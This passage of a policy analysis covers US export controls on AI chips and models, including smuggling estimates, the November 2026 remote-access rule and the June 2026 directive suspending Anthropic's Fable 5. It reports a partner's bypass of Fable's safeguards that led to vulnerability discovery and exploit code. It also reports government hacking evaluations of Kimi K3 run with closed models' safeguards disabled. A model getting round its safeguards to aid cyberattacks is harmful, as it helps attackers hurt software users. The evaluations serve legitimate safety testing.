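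The control on EUV machines has lasted longer than most of the others. The US government refused to allow exports of the H20 chip, reversed that decision within three months, and then approved a far stronger chip within half a year. A policy that changes this quickly is hard for a follower's developers to plan around, and the leader cannot rely on it for a lasting advantage.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

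Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 greatly restricts such rentals. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

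The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still requires licences for chips, not for the rental service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, wherever it is, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, including China. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

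*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for H100s, a cluster at the threshold would draw about one megawatt. The clusters that train leading models are far larger, so the rule covers far more than the largest training projects.

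The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as a unit. Ten separate data centres could each stay just below it and together provide Chinese customers with the equivalent of nearly 7,600 H100s. They would be poorly suited to training one large model, because training requires constant communication between chips. They could serve users of a finished model much more easily, since each request can go to a different site.

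The licence requirement still applies if an operator changes customers after importing the chips. For example, a data centre that imports 2,000 H100s for local hospitals needs a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Beijing developer instead. The requirement also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or posts on social media.

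BIS will review these licence applications case by case. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore need no licence to rent less than the threshold, but it would face case-by-case review if it rented more and a presumption of denial if it tried to buy the chips.

The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule therefore favours American companies in these countries.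 For example, an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for the chips, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

Foundries and chip packagers face stricter checks too. A foundry knows a chip's design but may not know who will use it or for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. The bureau exempted designers it had approved or authorised. For other designers, the presumption could be overcome in several ways, such as a trusted packager confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule removes some of these options for designers in places that need a licence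 for AI chips. A Chinese company can no longer use those options to have its chips made in a third country, and the stricter test will probably also affect designers in Singapore and Brazil.

The new requirements took effect for new shipments on 19 November 2026, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already in transit. Data centres already providing significant computing power to the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data centre deals are contestable.

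The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Framework. In place of national caps, BIS now threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements. Countries that do not need a licence today therefore have an incentive to police their data centres.

### The bills before Congress

A future administration could reverse the November rule as easily as this one repealed the Diffusion Framework. Congress is considering bills that would make some controls harder to undo. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, so BIS would no longer need to regulate it through the chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill on 9 December included three export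 control bills, but this act is not one of them.

The AI Overwatch Act, one of those three, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that it also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad.

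The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get American permission. This could slow the law's effect, because machines that BIS allowed companies to service could keep producing chips for years.

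None of the three bills was law on 9 December, though The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days. A day earlier, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had warned that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to oppose it. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the Dutch government insists on deciding for itself what its companies may export. In 2019 the United States needed Dutch consent to keep an EUV machine out of China, but the MATCH Act would set a 150-day deadline for the Dutch to agree.

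## What the chip controls have done to the gap

American controls have greatly reduced the number of AI chips China can make. They have had less effect on the computing power available to Chinese developers, and less still on the quality of Chinese models. The effect weakens at each step because Chinese developers also use American chips that they bought legally, got from smugglers or rent abroad.

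### Chip production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The difference in computing power is much larger, because Nvidia's chips are far faster. Researchers often compare chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its rated speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Huawei's projected output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million.

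Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had expected even less from Huawei. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that he told Congress the company would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. It also reports that a shell company working with Huawei had illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC by 2024. Those chips probably explain much of the difference between Lutnick's figure and Epoch AI's, which includes Ascends built from foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

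Memory is now the main limit on production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascends will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 have slower, ordinary memory, which is adequate for processing a user's prompt but poor for generating the answer. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

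CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI assumes in its model that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.) Even then, without foreign memory, Huawei would produce only about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

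Nvidia leads Huawei in both memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory, so more memory alone would not close the gap. In 2026, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia a nearly 200-fold advantage in total computing power. Epoch AI expects the memory advantage to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 and the per-gigabyte advantage to grow to ninefold, which would leave a gap of about 100-fold.

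Huawei's processors are weaker largely because SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. The number of wafers is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculates that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Huawei's Ascend processors.

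AI Frontiers argues that, with EUV machines from 2019 onwards, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. This assumes that Beijing would have invested heavily, as it has in older types of chip. The exact rank is guesswork, but SMIC would have had a straightforward way to make denser chips, and Chinese memory makers could have used the same machines.

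### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody has an exact count of the banned Nvidia chips in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smuggling was taking place. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the problem. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The hearing did not establish how many chips had been smuggled, and *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) calls that total the most important thing it should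 have established.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the AI computing power in China, and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI started with court cases and press reports alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. The estimate depends most on this last adjustment. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The true total would be 1.5 million if investigators detected 10% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they detected 25%, and under 190,000 if they detected 80%. Epoch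 AI considers that whole range of detection rates plausible.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the estimate also depends on whether those allegations are true. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia's auditors found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without this case, the alleged total would fall to about 170,000.

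Epoch AI also estimated the trade from the Chinese side, by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 530,000 Epoch estimated from cases of diversion. But the method builds on earlier work by the think tank CNAS (2025), whose researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces and called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

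SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the rate implied by Sastry and colleagues' figures, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. SemiAnalysis's figure is therefore near or above the top of Epoch AI's range, though it also covers most of 2026.

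*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) defends the estimate with trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan's customs service records where a shipment is going, while China's records where the goods were made. If a server made in Taiwan travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan.

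The 75-fold difference shows that a lot of trade takes an indirect route, but it doesn't show that the goods were banned. Customs statistics for neighbouring countries often disagree, as Nanos and colleagues concede, and this customs category also includes ordinary servers that companies can sell to China freely. It could also include H200s that the US government had licensed. The prices are better evidence that the goods were banned, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost.

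The public trade data still account for far less than 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. For 2024 and 2025, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Grunewald notes that servers worth about $2.5 billion in another smuggling case would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that rate, the suspicious trade in all three years would account for roughly 600 megawatts. Large-scale smuggling is now well established, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure is one firm's estimate, and the remainder depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

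Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The November 2026 rule has already disrupted this supply. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because no chip leaves the country.

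Legal sales have added surprisingly little since the US government approved the H200 for China in December 2025. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November for Beijing's permission to enter. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so the Chinese government is keeping nearly as much computing power from Chinese developers as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to 2025.

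### Computing power

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. The Chinese total consisted of about 2.7 million Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei chips. It excluded smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

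Counting chips overstates China's computing power because so many of its chips are weak. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted them in April 2025. That must have been around 1.5 million chips, but their combined rated speed equalled that of only about 220,000 H100s. The H20s were more useful than this comparison suggests for running trained models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

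Newer customs data from Epoch AI on chip shipments confirm the difference. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share of newly added computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

Other comparisons group chips by owner or designer. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese owners' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

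| Basis of comparison | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, end of 2025 (CSIS projection) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million |
| Computing power by location, added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies | just over 5% |
| Computing power by designer, 2026 output | 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia | 880,000 for Huawei |

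If a Singaporean company owns an Nvidia chip, keeps it in Malaysia and rents it to Alibaba, the chip counts as American by designer, Malaysian by location and Singaporean by owner. None of these comparisons counts it as China's, although a Chinese company uses it. Figures by designer are useful for studying Nvidia's market power, and figures by location for working out which data centres a government could shut down. Figures by user matter most for the race between developers, but they are the hardest to get.

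ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting legal purchases, domestic production, smuggling and rented capacity. As a check, ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China's AI workloads would require and got 2.8 million, though the author admits to a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought legally or made only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The gap between 1.2 and 2.7 million is broadly consistent with Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half the total. However, these estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both drew on CNAS's smuggling estimate, which Grunewald helped produce.

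CSIS argued that China could pool its chips so that at least one laboratory could train models as large as America's. It thought China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, as many as the largest American training runs used at the time. But Huawei's own hardware has not yet reached the scale of the largest American sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

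### The models and where they run

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, which is less than the difference in hardware would suggest. If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, in line with Epoch AI's figures of 72% and 10%, the formula from the earlier worked example gives a lead of about 11 months even if both countries' algorithms are equally good. Under the same assumption, a seven-month lead would imply that the United States has about 3.6 times as much computing power.

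Several things could explain the mismatch. Rented chips bring China's real share above 10%, and American developers split their larger total among competing projects. Distillation may also help Chinese developers. The growth rates in the worked example may be wrong, and benchmark scores may miss abilities in which American models are further ahead.

A test in July 2026 found a larger gap in one such ability, hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and Moonshot planned to release its weights within days of launch.

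One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate stages. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

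The other part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten.

One success in ten attempts, against six or seven, is weak evidence of the exact gap. The ExploitBench result is more convincing. If the 41 tasks are a fair sample, a model that fails all of them probably has a success rate below about 7%, far below the closed models' roughly 50%. The institutes had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users of those models would have got less help than the scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

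The network test also allows a rough estimate of the time lag. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company. Four months later, K3 completed just over half of the network test. If the two simulations were similarly difficult, K3 was perhaps half a year behind the best public models, which is close to the general average. But the leading models had improved a lot in those months, so even a short lag left a large difference in capability.

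K3 is also uncertain evidence about what China can achieve without American chips. Grunewald reports that, according to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, while Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights less than two weeks after announcing the model. If American models reached the public three months after completion and Chinese models reached it immediately, a seven-month gap between public models would mean a ten-month gap between developers. The comparisons could also overstate the lead if China conceals a major advance, which CSIS warns it might do for one or two years.

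The controls have been much more effective at limiting the spread of Chinese hardware than of Chinese models. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers found only one announced plan to use Ascend chips for AI abroad, a deal for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later withdrew the announcement. But Chinese models don't need Chinese chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that America's strength in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. The November rule would not stop a Brazilian company from running an open-weight Chinese model for its own customers.

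### Whether the controls worked

Judging the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, blamed the chip shortage on the bans and said "Money has never been the problem for us". But DeepSeek is one company, and American developers as a group have far more revenue to spend. Beijing also refused to let in most of the H200s, which shows that Chinese demand would not automatically have led to imports.

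China spent $18 billion on H20s, which provided 220,000 H100-equivalents. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, the same money would have bought roughly 720,000 H100s, or 500,000 more. Buyers of smuggled chips, who acquired 660,000 H100-equivalents, may also have paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. If so, their money would have bought another 330,000 to 660,000 without the markup.

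China had about two million H100-equivalents on its own territory at the end of 2025. With the same spending and no controls, it would have had 2.8 to 3.2 million. In the earlier worked example, denying a follower that much computing power adds only about two months to the lead. The effect of the chip bans could be larger, because Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought the best chips freely. It could also be smaller, because Huawei would have sold fewer chips without the bans. The calculation leaves out the controls on chipmaking machines, whose effects take longer to appear.

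AI Frontiers suggests that the controls may have limited how widely Chinese companies can deploy their models more than how well they can train them. Training requires many chips for a limited period, whereas serving millions of users requires them all the time. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict outside developers' access, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Media reports at the time, however, suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle. There could still have been a shortage, since many of the idle chips were in badly run data centres that could not serve models reliably.

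The distinction between training and deployment matters less as AI takes over more of the research. A developer needs chips to run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, just as it does to serve paying customers. A chip shortage that at first only limits sales could then also slow the development of better models.

Critics worry that the controls speed up China's search for substitutes, and Huawei's rising output and Beijing's reluctance to import H200s support this view. But the substitutes are not yet good enough for many of the most demanding jobs. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. The two main types of control have opposite effects on substitution, because a ban on finished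 chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them.

Supporters argue that the controls work with a delay. CSIS expected China to keep up for a few years by combining smuggled chips, weaker legal ones and domestic production, and then to fall behind once training a leading model takes millions of chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. A delay would explain how China can have both weak chip factories and strong models. It is also a convenient argument for supporters, because it lets them dismiss the lack of a clear effect on models so far.

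The next two years should provide a better test, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out and the November rule has made renting chips harder. If Chinese models are still only about seven months behind at the end of 2028, despite much less access to foreign chips and memory, it will be hard to argue that the hardware controls just needed more time.

If the supporters are right, stopping the leak of foreign chips could lengthen the American lead. Suppose it stopped and Chinese developers eventually had only a twenty-fifth of America's computing power, roughly the present ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's. With equally good algorithms, the worked example gives an American lead of almost 18 months, compared with about 11 months if America had seven times as much computing power. Smuggling and offshore rental have weakened a policy meant to keep China from dominating AI,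 but they have also helped to keep the American lead short.

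## Export controls on finished AI models

A government can also restrict exports of a model after a developer has trained it. This first affects companies in the leading country, which hold the model and have to turn foreign customers away, whereas chip controls affect countries that are behind and cannot buy the hardware.

### The weights rule of 2025

The United States first tried to control exports of finished models through the Diffusion Framework, the Biden administration's January 2025 plan for rationing AI computing power by country. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the framework created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that speed, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach the threshold.

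The rule had wide exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that it excluded open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send controlled weights anywhere except to arms-embargoed countries. The exception for weaker closed models would have grown over time, because whenever a developer released a stronger open-weight model, the closed models below it would have dropped out of 4E091. A Chinese company could therefore have removed American models from the control by releasing a better open-weight model.

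The Trump administration never enforced the framework and did not replace it with another control on weights. Even in force, 4E091 would not have restricted ordinary use, because someone who prompts a closed model over the internet receives an answer while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software against hackers.

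On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, the company now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees at its own offices in the United States.

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied under protest, and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every leading developer would essentially halt new releases.

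Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For the next few days, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use the version with more safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said the reason was Anthropic's commitments, including a promise to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had worried officials, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models,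 staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research.

### What is known about the trigger

Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so its terms and legal grounds are public. The government's reasons are less clear, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

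The government and Anthropic agree that a partner company, which Anthropic identifies as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the technique could have made a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

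Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers, because Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model that American licences don't cover.

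Other explanations rest on thinner evidence. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but cautions that it comes from a single source. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two more theories, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and that the order continued a feud over Anthropic's attempt to restrict military uses of its models. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skill. That is consistent with a grudge, but also with a hurried response to one alarming demonstration.

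### How access became an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The notice takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas this one covered every foreigner.

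The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives that worry some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The military intelligence ground does not seem to cover civilian users in countries such as Canada.

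A more basic question is whether a user who only gets answers has received an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control. The weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign staff inside the company. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for something like a cyberattack tool. The letter appears to have restricted the third, access to the running model, which is the broadest option and has the weakest legal support.

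Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that answering a prompt is a release. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not reveal it. The rules also exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This exemption weakens an objection the government could raise, that distillation lets a competitor copy part of a model through its answers. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should hardly make answering a prompt one.

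The Treasury could not easily get round this with its sanctions powers. Those powers already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which may include text generated by a model.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so there was much less for a court to block. In its November rule on remote access, BIS avoided treating the rental itself as an export, which suggests some caution about the legal theory behind the order. Mayer Brown reads the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers think BIS needs more authority to control such access.

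### Review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to promise a gentler approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The section on releases states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

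Officials finished the framework's details in early August. They have not made public which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are (Fortune, 2026). A smaller developer therefore has no published standard to aim for.

The government has also influenced releases without a formal order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release, and the public launch came less than two weeks late. Adam Conner, a critic of the administration, argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable reading of the timing, though OpenAI may also have thought the request sensible.

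In September six companies signed a further set of commitments with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

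Federal review before release is still formally voluntary in December 2026. But the government has strong informal leverage, because Commerce can send another letter, and a developer would have to obey it or fight it in court while its product was offline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of intermediate options, such as a standard test and a proportionate remedy. Anthropic itself wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases under a transparent procedure.

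### Whom the control restrains

A ban on foreign access costs the leader money. If a developer earns 40% of its revenue abroad, losing all of that for 18 days would cost it about 2% of a year's revenue, which a large company can absorb. Losing it permanently would be far worse. If the developer ended up with 40% less computing power, its lead would shrink by almost three months, according to the formula from the earlier worked example. During a brief ban, however, the developer could do research on the chips that had served foreign customers, so its progress might not slow at all.

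Losing foreign staff could hurt developers sooner. The ban did not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, who include many people born abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American developers at up to 70%, but it overstates the effect in concluding that the ban locked most of the engineers out of their own models. Still, Rozenshtein warns that the staff the ban did cover may include some of the people who would have to repair a model's safeguards. Commerce exempted the affected staff after two weeks.

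The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using both models to build the next ones. Review before release has the same limitation, because a developer that holds a model back for 30 days can keep using it internally. At the ninefold annual growth in the worked example, the developer's newest systems would have about 20% more effective computing power behind them after a month's delay than the model it held back. A control on foreign access also makes distillation harder for the follower, which could lengthen the lead slightly.

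The June case supports, up to a point, the idea that a government veto can keep a company from becoming dominant. Anthropic had one of the world's most capable models and withdrew it within hours of receiving a letter. But it obeyed because it depends on American courts, customers and data centres. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the letter. The veto is useful only if officials use it before a company gains that advantage, which requires knowing what the company has built. The promised early access may therefore matter more here than the power to stop sales.

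Opponents argue that such controls simply move dominance from a company to a state. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials could use access restrictions as political leverage over the industry. In Conner's example, a president could secretly let one political party use the latest models before an election and deny them to the other.

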